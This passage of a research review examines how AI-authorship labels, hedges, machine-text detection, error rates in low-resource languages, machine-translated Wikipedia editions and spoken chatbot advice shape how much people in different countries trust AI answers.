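If the local view is right, a translated hedge could leave reliance unchanged or even raise it. The studies of Turkish verb endings and Classical Chinese courtesies make this plausible, but they examined how people and models express doubt, and neither tested whether readers would act on an answer. The effect also seems more likely in languages that AI researchers know less well than French, German and Japanese.

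Researchers have begun to measure how well models' stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones in low-resource languages. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, asked seven openly available models to answer translated test questions in 16 African languages and state their confidence as a percentage. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher stated confidence 71% of the time in English but only 54% in the African languages. Guessing would give 50%. The instructions were in English, and the models were much less accurate in the African languages, so the gap may partly reflect harder questions. Even so, a Wolof speaker would have little reason to take a high percentage from one of these models as a sign that an answer was right. Nobody has measured how often Wolof speakers rely on confident answers, so their risk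 of overreliance is unknown.

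## Does knowing that AI wrote a text lower belief in it everywhere?

An AI label can make readers doubt a whole text, not just one statement as a hedge does. Readers are seeing more of these labels because governments have begun to require them. China's rules took effect in September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act also requires labels on some AI-generated content. One aim of labeling is to make readers more careful about what they believe. The largest experiments on how readers react to labels come from Britain and the United States.

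### The label penalty in Britain and the United States

In the usual experiment, everyone reads the same text, but a randomly chosen group also sees a notice that AI wrote it. If that group believes the text less, the notice is the likely cause.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used an unusually good sample of 3,861 British adults from a panel that a polling company built by picking postal addresses at random. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also made people less interested in the policy, but had no detectable effect on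 their support for it or on their general worry about misinformation.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found a penalty of similar size. In their first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines. Half were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of the 16. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated how likely they would be to share them. When Altay and Gilardi labelled all the AI-written headlines, ratings of those headlines fell by 0.17 points on a six-point scale. Across the whole experiment, an AI label lowered a headline's rating by 2.66 percentage points, while a label saying "false" lowered it by 9.33. The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike, so there is little sign that it helped readers tell them apart.

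Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than human headlines about the same stories. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.17 points, so a labeled ChatGPT headline would rate about the same as an unlabeled human one, though the 0.17 combines accuracy with willingness to share.

In 2026, Kim, Lee and Park pooled 41 effects from 31 studies of news and found a small penalty for text labeled as AI-written rather than human-written. The penalty was larger when a person had actually written the text. They tested three factors that might explain differences between studies, but country was not one of them.

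Some experiments find almost no penalty for AI text. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people rated human-written news, health, travel or joke texts. When participants thought AI had written or helped write a text, they thought less of its creator but found the text just as trustworthy. In Ptaszek and Metzger's *Equally Credible?* (2026), participants rated items with AI and human labels about equally credible, apart from a slight preference for human social media posts. The ratings in Li and Aral's experiment on search answers also showed no clear penalty.

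### What readers take the label to mean

Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, which gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated", may explain some of this variation. Participants who read that AI had only polished the text, or had written a first draft, did not rate the headlines lower. Those who read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article did, as did those who saw the label without a definition. Readers who see only the label therefore seem to assume that no human was involved.

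Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also found that the label lowered belief less when people first read a short explanation of generative AI, though they had expected the opposite. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were not sure. Far more people use AI now, so the penalty in Britain may have changed.

If the penalty depends on what people think the label means, translating the label could change the penalty. For example, if the usual label in some language suggests that AI only helped with the writing, the penalty could disappear in that language even if its readers felt the same way as British readers about text written entirely by AI.

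Epstein and colleagues asked people in several countries, including the United States, Mexico and Brazil, how they understood different labels. MIT Sloan reports that participants mostly linked "AI manipulated" with content made using AI, and that they linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. According to Altay and Gilardi, participants considered "AI-generated" the most appropriate label. These findings are useful for choosing a label, but the survey did not measure whether people believed a labelled text less.

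### Labels in Germany, Russia and China

*ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?* (Beckmann, Link and Bachl, 2025) tested arguments for flu vaccination on 1,029 people in Germany. Participants consistently rated arguments with an AI label as lower in quality than arguments with a medical expert's name or no label. The comparison with unlabelled arguments is more informative, since people would rate most authors below a medical expert on this topic.

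The largest penalty comes from Russia. Matveev and Matveeva (2026), in *Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts*, recruited 183 Russian-speaking volunteers, mostly university students, to read an AI-written passage about superconductors. Average trust was 5.6 on a seven-point scale without a label and 4.1 with the label "AI-generated". This drop is 25% of the scale's range, about six times the British figure. With the label "AI-generated, human-edited", average trust was 5.4. This fits Altay and Gilardi's explanation that readers object mainly to text without human supervision.

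Chance differences between the students can't explain a gap of 1.5 points. With about 61 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.1 to 1.9. But everyone read the same short text, so the result might not hold for texts on other subjects. Some of the published figures also conflict. In one table, students who saw the "human-edited" label understood the passage slightly better than those who saw no label, and in another they understood it slightly worse. The direction of the label effect is therefore more believable than its size.

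In China, the effects of AI labels have varied with the kind of content. Chen, Lai and colleagues (*See, trust, and interact*, 2026) ran a field experiment with 60 students at a county high school in Henan province and analysed questionnaires from 54 of them. Students saw social media replies from AI bots and news posts with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw simple labels such as "Image is AI-generated" (translated), and a third saw more detailed ones.

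The simple label raised students' trust in the bots and their willingness to interact with them, but lowered their trust in the news posts. The detailed label on the pictures, which included a warning to be careful, made students less willing to share the posts. Chen and colleagues suggest that students are relaxed about AI in conversation but become sceptical when a post's credibility matters.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With about 18 students in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The researchers also tested many outcomes, so some of the significant results may be due to chance. The labels were on the bot accounts and the pictures, so the experiment does not show how students react to learning that AI wrote a news text.

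Findings about false information are more worrying. Li and Yang (2024), at Beijing Normal University, concluded that labels did no harm overall but could slightly raise the perceived accuracy of misinformation. This pattern was stronger in another experiment, in which 433 people in China rated eight posts about food and health that GPT-4 had written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. A red warning that AI had generated the content lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale, or 5% of its range. But it raised the credibility of false posts, so readers would have been better at telling true posts from false ones without it.

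The choice of posts may explain this reversal. In a pilot test, the researchers kept accurate posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. The label may simply make readers less sure of their own judgment, which would move every rating a little towards the middle of the scale. Ratings of the accurate posts would then fall and ratings of the false ones would rise, even if readers had no particular opinion of AI. Testing this would require false posts that most people find convincing. If the label lowered belief in those, Chinese readers might not differ much from Altay and Gilardi's participants.

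### Changing the author without telling the reader

A label experiment keeps the text the same and changes what readers know about it. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) instead varied who had written the text and didn't tell readers until the end.

A preregistered experiment ran in May and June 2025 with 27,227 members of online panels in 27 European countries. Each person judged eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. Four came from people and four from GPT-4o, and half of each set were false. On a four-point scale of how real the items seemed, true items averaged 2.60 and false ones 2.15, while AI items averaged 2.40 and human items 2.34. The difference between true and false items was more than seven times as large as the difference between AI and human items.

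The gap in ratings between true and false items varied by country, but the gap between AI and human items was small nearly everywhere. Better-educated people and those who did well on a test of reflective thinking were better at telling true items from false, but they still rated AI and human items about the same.

Stefkovics and Gere found that GPT-4o's news items were about as convincing as human ones, but their participants did not know which items AI had written. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Europeans mind when AI writes their news. The result would have been the same even if an AI label lowered belief in all 27 countries as much as it did among the Russian students.

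Even that conclusion is weaker for languages other than English. GPT-4o wrote its items in English and local experts translated them, so most participants judged a human translation, which may have removed mistakes or odd phrases that GPT-4o would have produced in their language. The AI items also came with AI-generated pictures and the human items mostly with news photographs, so the ratings reflect both text and image. Because every country used the same 24 items, the agreement between countries may be partly due to the choice of items.

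### Recognising machine text without a label

If readers could recognise AI text without a label, they might distrust it as much as labelled AI text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that they cannot. Their participants, mostly European and university-educated, rated news texts on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and gave machine and human texts almost the same average score.

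However, the experiment is weak evidence that readers cannot tell human texts from machine-written ones, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If participants saw human texts in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments were of human texts, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The reported totals also conflict, since 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts must have made at least 5,270 judgments, not 2,318.

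Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, reached the opposite conclusion with very different readers. They asked 19 native speakers of nine languages, who all worked with language models, to identify the human text in almost 9,000 examples. On average, they were right 87.6% of the time. The table shows some of the results.

| Texts | Experts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
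| Russian news | 1 | 100% |
| Chinese question-and-answer posts (GPT-4o) | 5 | 99.6% |
| Japanese news | 2 | 86.4% |
| Hindi news | 1 | 85.2% |
| Vietnamese news | 1 | 80.3% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | 2 | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | 1 | 50.7% |
| Arabic dialect tweets | 1 | 50.1% |

The type of text matters at least as much as the language, so these results don't reliably rank languages. Accuracy in Vietnamese was 80% for news and no better than chance for Wikipedia. Arabic news was also easy to identify, at 93% in one set and 100% in another. Where only one person judged a language, that person's skill can't be separated from the difficulty of the language.

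Detection can fail badly, as it did with the Arabic tweets. In the Levantine dialect, the expert judged 85% of GPT-4o's tweets to be human-written, but only 69% of the tweets that people had written. A label would therefore give this reader information about authorship that they could not reliably get from the text.

Most of these tests were also easier than ordinary reading. Except for the tweets, the experts whose results appear in the table saw a human text and a machine text side by side and had to say which was which. A reader online usually sees one text at a time. On a standard model of perception, in which each text gives the reader a noisy impression of how human it is, someone who is right 88% of the time with pairs would be right only about 80% of the time with single texts:

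pairs: 88% correct, which is 1.175 standard deviations above chance on the bell curve

single texts: 1.175 ÷ √2 = 0.83 standard deviations, or about 80% correct

Wang, Xing and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human ability to recognise machine text, and they say ordinary readers would probably do worse. Their results therefore don't show how often a typical Hindi or Kazakh speaker would recognise it.

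Comparisons of ordinary readers are rarer and harder to interpret. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which English, German and Chinese speakers judged texts in their own language. German speakers were less likely than Americans to mistake AI text for human writing. They may have been better at spotting it, or just quicker to suspect that any text was AI-generated.

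In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) showed 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries ten true articles about South Africa and ten false versions by GPT-4o, all in English. Participants rated each article from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). Schlippe and colleagues report that the South Africans were better than the other participants at recognising true articles but worse at recognising false ones.

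They report the results as distances from a perfect score. Converting these back into average ratings gives a simpler picture:

| Readers | True articles | False AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Others | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Neither group rated the true articles higher than the false ones. The 56 South Africans, who were mostly young and reading about their own country, found GPT-4o's false stories as believable as real ones. They also rated all the articles higher than the other group did, perhaps because they trust news more, which Schlippe and colleagues give as a partial explanation. Because every AI article was false and every human article was true, the experiment can't show whether readers noticed AI authorship.

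### How far the penalty transfers

The direction of the label effect transfers better than its size, at least for accurate news and science texts. People in Britain, the United States, Germany, Russia and China all rated such texts lower when they were labelled as AI-written. But the Chinese experiments also suggest that a label can raise trust in a bot or belief in a false post. If those results hold up, they favour the local view.

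The size of the penalty is difficult to compare across countries because the experiments used different texts, labels and questions. It was about 3% of the scale in Altay and Gilardi's American experiment, 4% in Britain, 5% for accurate posts in China and 25% in Russia. The first three figures would fit the universal view, but the Russian one does not, though any of those differences in method could explain the gap. The most reasonable guess for accurate texts in widely spoken languages is the recalibration view, that there is a penalty everywhere but its size varies.

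No one seems to have run the same label experiment in several languages, which would be the most direct way to test whether the effect holds everywhere. Researchers would need to show the same true and false texts in each language and randomly vary the label. They would also need to ask readers what they think the label means, and ask those who saw no label whether they suspected AI. Otherwise, a small drop in belief in one language could mean that its readers don't mind AI authorship, that they took the label to mean light editing, or that those who saw no label had already guessed that AI wrote the text.

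The experiments above also tested written labels on people who can read them, so they don't show how a label affects someone who hears a text read aloud. Their reported results don't include the effect of a label on readers of low-resource languages. Models make more mistakes in those languages, so a general suspicion of AI text might be more justified there than in English.

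## Can readers catch AI errors in low-resource languages?

The same level of trust in a chatbot can be fairly safe in English and dangerous in a low-resource language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two mothers each ask a chatbot 100 questions about their children's health, one in English and one in Hausa. Each acts on half of the answers straight away and checks the other half first. The chatbot gets 5 answers wrong in English and 30 in Hausa. Checking reveals a mistake 80% of the time in English, where there is plenty to read, but only 20% of the time in Hausa. The mothers then act on this many wrong answers:

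English: 5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 3

Hausa: 30 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 27

In a survey, the two mothers would report equal trust in the chatbot, yet the Hausa speaker acts on nine times as many wrong answers. The model makes six times as many mistakes in Hausa, and she acts on a share of them 1.5 times as large because they are harder to check. The overreliance risk that Rathi and colleagues calculated includes the mistakes but not the difficulty of checking them. She may not be able to spot a mistake from the wording either, because a model can state a wrong dose in a fluent sentence.

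In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, participants who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when its first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Such trust therefore does more harm where the chatbot is wrong more often.

### Error rates by language

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models on medical questions in 12 languages. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash did best, getting 22.75% of its answers wrong across all the languages. OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers set to reason as little as possible, got 24.02% wrong, and Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet got 24.81% wrong. Error rates for models that anyone can download ranged from about 25% to 85%.

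These averages hide large differences between languages. Nearly every model did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language, English or Spanish. For example, a hypothetical model that got 40% of answers wrong in these four languages and 15% wrong in the other eight would have an average error rate of about 23%, much like Gemini-2.5-Flash's.

Most of this evidence comes from exam-style questions, which are unlike the questions a worried parent would type. Yang and colleagues also tested 30 open-ended health questions in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and the gaps remained. A shortage of training text seems to cause much of the gap. When the researchers trained small models on medical text in all 12 languages, performance improved by nearly 40% on average, and more than threefold in the best low-resource case.

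Languages of rich countries can have the same problem. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) measured how often five downloadable models hallucinated in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. Rates were higher in the languages with less training text, particularly Icelandic, where up to 60% of answers from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally hallucinated less. Software counted the hallucinations, so if it is less accurate in Icelandic than in English, the true gap could be larger or smaller.

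The choice of model can matter as much as the language. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested clinical answers in Hausa. Models small enough for a clinic to run on its own computers scored worse in Hausa than in English, close to or within the range the study classed as harmful. The most advanced model tested wrote fluent Hausa that followed clinical guidelines. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than the ones Yang and colleagues tested, so their error rates are probably lower. But people with poor internet access, many of whom speak low-resource languages, may have to depend on small models.

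### What readers can check against

Speakers of low-resource languages often get fewer references with an answer. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested several AI products with the same three mental health questions in seven languages. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English but 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers had none. Google's AI Overviews cited no sources in 30% of Hindi answers. The AI search service Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language, so the shortage depends partly on how companies design their products.

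Readers also need references they can use. Only 37.6% of the sources cited for Twi questions were in Twi or on a national web domain. A Twi speaker who reads no English would have little use for most of the rest.

A reader who checks a chatbot's Swahili answer against Swahili Wikipedia may be comparing it with other machine-generated text. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) audited 106 Swahili Wikipedia articles and flagged 41.5% as products of bots or of Wikipedia's translation tool. The share was 15% in Hindi and 7% or less in most European languages. A flagged article is not necessarily wrong, since someone may have corrected it.

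Asking a second AI to check an answer also helps less in low-resource languages. *Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models spot invented statements in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, and found that they did best in English and worst in Hindi. Human experts can be hard to find as well. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in many languages, reports that too few clinicians could be recruited to check every language, and a patient is unlikely to find one more easily.

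Readers are left with their own knowledge, which works for some subjects. In the detection study by Wang, Xing and colleagues, people tended to trust human answers more than machine ones on local matters, such as restaurants or tutors in a particular town, where models often got the facts wrong. Similarly, a Hausa-speaking trader might notice a wrong answer about the nearest market but accept a wrong dose of a medicine.

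Even then, personal knowledge is not always enough. Schlippe and colleagues report that the South Africans who believed GPT-4o's false English-language stories as readily as real ones had relied heavily on what they knew about their country. These readers also looked for concrete details such as examples and statistics, which a model can easily invent.

### Does clumsy wording warn readers?

Models often write awkwardly in low-resource languages. Readers may take the odd grammar as a sign that the facts are unreliable too, which would offset some of the effect of the model's extra errors on what they believe. Or they may accept the text because they seldom see anything better. Someone whose phone menus, medicine leaflets and government notices are all stilted translations has little reason to treat stilted wording as a warning, and may be glad to get an answer in her own language.

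No experiment with readers of an African, South Asian or Indigenous language seems to have tested these predictions against each other. The closest study is *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, in which 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan judged a chatbot's advice. They followed 84.7% of its correct advice and 58.7% of its incorrect advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The study had no comparison group of English readers, and the researchers did not vary how natural the wording was.

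The researchers varied who seemed to be speaking. Workers liked the chatbot best when it told stories about other health workers, but they then often trusted its wrong advice. They liked it least when it wrote in the formal voice of the health department, but they were then more likely to pause and cross-check. This slightly supports the idea that stiff wording makes readers careful. But bureaucratic language is different from bad grammar, and the workers may have been reacting to the department. If so, they were judging the speaker more than the sentences, which fits the local view better.

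Clumsy wording also helps readers spot errors only if wrong answers are clumsier than right ones. A Hausa speaker would immediately notice some of the failures in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*. One small model returned nothing for most Hausa prompts, and another answered a substantial minority of them in Swahili, an unrelated language. Readers need a warning more when a harmful answer is in readable Hausa.

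Awkward text can also be accurate. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a check of AI-written Welsh summaries. The proofreader found very few factual mistakes and no invented information, but many overly literal translations, such as "quiet films" for silent films. A Welsh reader who took the odd phrasing as a sign of false content would have rejected largely accurate summaries.

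Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and 80% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones sound awkward. A reader who rejects every awkward answer avoids 24 wrong answers but loses 42 correct ones. Of the 34 answers she still accepts, 6 are wrong. Awkward wording will also become a less useful warning sign if models learn to write a language smoothly before they get their facts right in it.

A direct test would show Hausa speakers true and false answers, each in natural and clumsy Hausa, and record which ones they act on. If clumsy wording lowers belief in true and false answers equally, it makes readers more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Repeating the test in English would show whether the effect transfers. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether Hausa readers miss fluent errors more often than English readers or about as often, as the universal view predicts.

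### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Machine text can stay online for years even when it is so bad that any fluent reader would notice. Greenlandic has about 57,000 speakers, and its Wikipedia had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study the language, took charge of it. He began by deleting almost everything, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Much of the text came from people who did not speak Greenlandic and had used machine translation. Eurac Research's *Greenland* reports that it contained meaningless words and absurd factual claims, and that many pages looked plausible only to outsiders.

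In September 2025, Wikimedia's language committee decided to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, which records the decision, reports that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that most articles were short or unintelligible. A single active administrator had been removing the nonsense.

The Greenlandic case shows that very bad text puts off people who know the language. It also shows that errors remain unless someone who notices them has the time and desire to correct them. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes a report that Wikipedia editors elsewhere restricted a number of contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations added errors. But the Greenlandic pages offer little evidence of how ordinary Greenlanders would judge a well-written falsehood, which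 is harder to spot.

Other small Wikipedia editions have similar problems. Volunteers working in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages with more than several sentences contained such text. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) cites research showing that native speakers cannot understand some of the text in small editions. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that editors working in African languages struggle to find source material in those languages, which may lead well-meaning editors to translate from English.

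Models then learn from these pages. MIT Technology Review cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training text for AI translation of some African languages with millions of speakers, including Yoruba and Shona. A model that learns from a mistranslated page may repeat its errors. A reader who looks up the model's answer may then find the same page and reasonably but wrongly take the match as confirmation.

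### Whether bad answers in one language affect use in another

People who notice that an AI works poorly in one language may also use it less in a language where it works well. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Mind the Gap!* with 32 bilingual people in writing-related jobs. Each wrote two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. Half wrote in English first and half in Spanish first, and each group had equal numbers of native English and native Spanish speakers. The writers could use an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that follows instructions better in English than in Spanish. The most persuasive advertisements earned a bonus.

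Writers who began in English used the assistant's text generator 28 times for their English advertisements. Those who had already worked in Spanish used it only 10 times, and their English advertisements resembled the AI's text less. The assistant was equally good at English in both cases, so the two groups would have used it equally if they had judged each language separately. Biswas and colleagues conclude that writers carried their experience with Spanish over to English. Erlei and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in a more abstract setting, where people who saw an AI make errors in one prediction task relied on it less in an unrelated one.

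For Spanish, the order had the opposite effect. Writers who started in English used the Spanish text generator more than those who started in Spanish, although the two groups' final Spanish advertisements resembled the AI's text about equally.

These results could also reflect existing differences between the two groups. The 16 people who wrote in English first used the generator more in both languages than the other 16 did. More of them may have liked such tools, or a few enthusiasts may account for much of the difference. The English result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the Spanish result does not independently confirm it because it comes from the same writers. A group that wrote two English advertisements would have shown how much people's use changes the second time, even when the language stays the same.

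In a second experiment, 720 people living in the United States each read an advertisement for the charity and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Donations did not detectably differ according to the order in which the writers had used the two languages. Readers could not tell who had written the advertisements. Of those who read a purely human one, 57% thought it came from an AI, compared with 54% of those who read one involving an AI. Spanish-speaking women who believed an AI had written the advertisement gave £0.73 on average, while those who believed a person had written it gave £0.94. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so women less inclined to give may have been quicker to suspect AI.

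The writing experiment measured how much people used the assistant, not whether they caught its mistakes, and Spanish is a high-resource language. Biswas and colleagues think the effect could be stronger for a low-resource language, where the AI's output is worse. It could also be weaker, because a very large gap in quality might lead people to judge the AI separately in each language. If the effect is real and extends to Hausa speakers, a few bad answers in Hausa could lead them to ignore good advice in English.

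### Switching to English

Many multilingual people already use AI in English. In *RealityTest*, only 13% of participants in the Hindi group, most of whom lived in India, used AI in Hindi. All 238 prompts in *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) were in English or Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Neither study establishes whether any of these people switched languages because they expected better answers. Schooling in English or the nuisance of typing in Hindi script could also explain the numbers.

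If a chatbot's English answers are more accurate, switching to English can be safer even for people who are bad at judging them. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong in Hindi and 10% wrong in English, and a woman catches 40% of the mistakes in Hindi and none in English. In every 100 answers, she would miss 12 mistakes in Hindi and 10 in English. Staying with Hindi would be safer only if she caught more than half of its mistakes, or if she misunderstood enough of the correct English answers to offset the difference.

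Users may misunderstand a chatbot's reply. One of the Indian prompts reads, "My throat is red, and i have sour through with some cough". A chatbot can easily work out that this means a sore throat and reply in fluent English. But if the writer's English is limited, they may find the reply hard to judge, and missing a word such as "unless" could make them take the advice to mean the opposite. They could also easily miss hedges.

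Switching languages can also lead a chatbot to give the wrong country's rules. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) describes how a chatbot that treats the language of a question as a clue to the user's country can give a coherent answer about the wrong agencies or procedures. An Indian who asks in English about sick pay might get an answer that is correct in Britain. More English sources would not help her if she checked the answer on a British website.

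No study seems to have measured how well people who switch to English judge the answers they get. Only people who know some English can switch, so those who have to rely on answers in a low-resource language are likely to have the fewest other sources to check those answers against.

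## Do people who listen instead of reading judge AI answers differently?

A person who cannot read can still send a chatbot a voice message and listen to the reply. Charities and companies now offer spoken advice of this kind to farmers and health workers in South Asia and Africa. The experiments on references, hedges and labels mostly tested people looking at a screen, so their results may not hold for listeners. Speech itself may change how people judge an answer. There is also an older question of whether learning to read changes how people decide what is true.

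### Writing, speech and belief

The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt argued in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963) that writing makes people more critical because it preserves old statements for comparison. One of their examples comes from Gonja, in northern Ghana, where people said around 1900 that the founder of the state had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of its seven divisions. Two of the divisions later disappeared. When researchers recorded the story again some sixty years later, the founder had five sons. With no written version to check, people had probably adjusted the story to fit the present without noticing.

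In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), the literary scholar Walter Ong argued that people in oral cultures do not examine a statement separately from the person who makes it. Ong drew on interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told villagers that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One villager replied that he had never seen a white bear himself but could believe an old man who had.

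A chatbot has no first-hand experience of what it describes. If Walter Ong is right about oral cultures, a listener in one might refuse to believe an AI voice because nobody she knows vouches for it. Or she might associate the voice with someone, such as the government or the neighbour who owns the phone, and believe it as much as she believes them. It is unclear from Ong's theory which is more likely.

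The main reply is that differences between readers and non-readers may come from school, where most people learn to read. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the effects of reading and schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia. Some Vai had learned the local script at home and used it for letters and accounts. Others read Arabic for religious study, others had learned English at school, and many could not read. On puzzles like Luria's, people who had been to school explained their answers better, but those who read only the Vai script did about as well as those who could not read. Readers of the Vai script did better on narrower tasks that resembled letter writing, such as explaining a game to someone who could not see the board.

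Brian Street argued in *Literacy in Theory and Practice* (1984) that the effects of reading on the mind depend on who teaches it and what people use it for. In the Iranian villages he studied, men who had learned to read in religious schools adapted the skill to keeping accounts for a growing fruit trade.

On Scribner and Cole's evidence, a farmer who never went to school may be good at checking a chatbot's advice about her own crops but struggle to rate its accuracy from one to five for a researcher. On Street's argument, it also matters what people already associate with a recorded voice, which might remind them of a radio health campaign or a salesman.

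### What listeners use to judge an answer

In Li and Aral's experiment, references slightly raised belief in an answer and orange highlighting lowered it. Neither works in speech, because a listener can't open a source that the voice names, and a spoken warning is over in seconds. A reader unsure about "no more than twice a day" can look at the words again, while a listener who replays a voice message needs longer to find the right sentence. Listening also demands more attention than looking, as Ma and Liu (2020) point out in *Challenges in Supporting Exploratory Search through Voice Assistants*. Tone of voice doesn't help much either, since speech software usually reads a guess as steadily as a fact.

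Listeners notice whether the device has understood them. *Evaluating Trust in the Context of Conversational Information Systems* (Aribandi, Agrawal and Chakraborty, 2021) tested four versions of a Hindi farming chatbot on five people with poor reading skills, none of them farmers. When asked to rank the versions, they preferred the two that had a cartoon face and greeted them by name, and they liked the female voice best. But when they rated each conversation separately, they gave low trust scores whenever the chatbot misunderstood them, regardless of the version. The preferences are weak evidence because the study was a small pilot of technology that is now obsolete.

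It is more believable that being understood affects trust because experienced users show something similar. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research which found that trust in voice assistants depended on the quality of the interaction but not on the quality of the information. In the paper's own interviews and survey, people more readily forgave an assistant that misread an ambiguous request, for which they often blamed themselves, than one that kept listening after they had finished speaking. If this holds for people who cannot read, better speech recognition could raise their trust in a chatbot without making its information more reliable.

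Developers also consider accent and vocabulary important. Babu and Ramadugo (2026), in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, describe local terms and natural conversation as essential to an AI voice service for Indian farmers. Testers of ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan, complained that its Hindi was "too pure", and its developers changed the translation software. Such changes make answers easier to understand and may also make them easier to believe, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on belief separately.

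Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024) also found in *ASHABot* that some users imagined a person behind the chatbot. One health worker thought a woman was answering because the voice was female. Another typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she assumed the man who had introduced her to the chatbot would read it. This supports the idea that people look for a speaker when they don't have one. But these women could read, and they normally used WhatsApp to talk to people, so inexperience with chatbots explains their mistake at least as well as an oral culture does.

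### Use and satisfaction

Most field studies measure how much people use or like a service. The largest deployment described in detail is Farmer.Chat, which answers farming questions in text or speech. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, report that 8,805 people in Kenya sent it more than 225,000 questions. In a telephone survey of 20 users, 16 were satisfied or extremely satisfied. The researchers also held focus groups with 199 regular users and, later, with 20 women who advise other farmers.

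These figures are weak evidence about people who cannot read. The 8,805 users included government advisers and farmers chosen as leaders by their communities, and the focus groups left out people who had tried the chatbot and given up. One lead farmer asked for simple English and less mathematics because some farmers "didn't go to school". Other projects report similar enthusiasm. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) covers five voice-capable tools in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, and reports high satisfaction in a study of 800 farmers. *Development and feasibility testing of an artificially intelligent chatbot* found that caregivers in a poor urban area of Pakistan accepted a chatbot that answered questions about vaccines in Urdu. Users may be satisfied with wrong advice if it sounds helpful, so these results don't show whether the advice was good.

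In Kenya, many people decided whether to trust the chatbot by trying its advice on a small part of their land, and they told others about it only if it worked. This is a careful way to check a claim, and it needs no writing, which counts against the idea that only readers examine statements critically. However, it works only when the result is quick, visible and harmless, so a farmer can test a planting distance on one row of maize, but a mother can't test a vaccine schedule this way.

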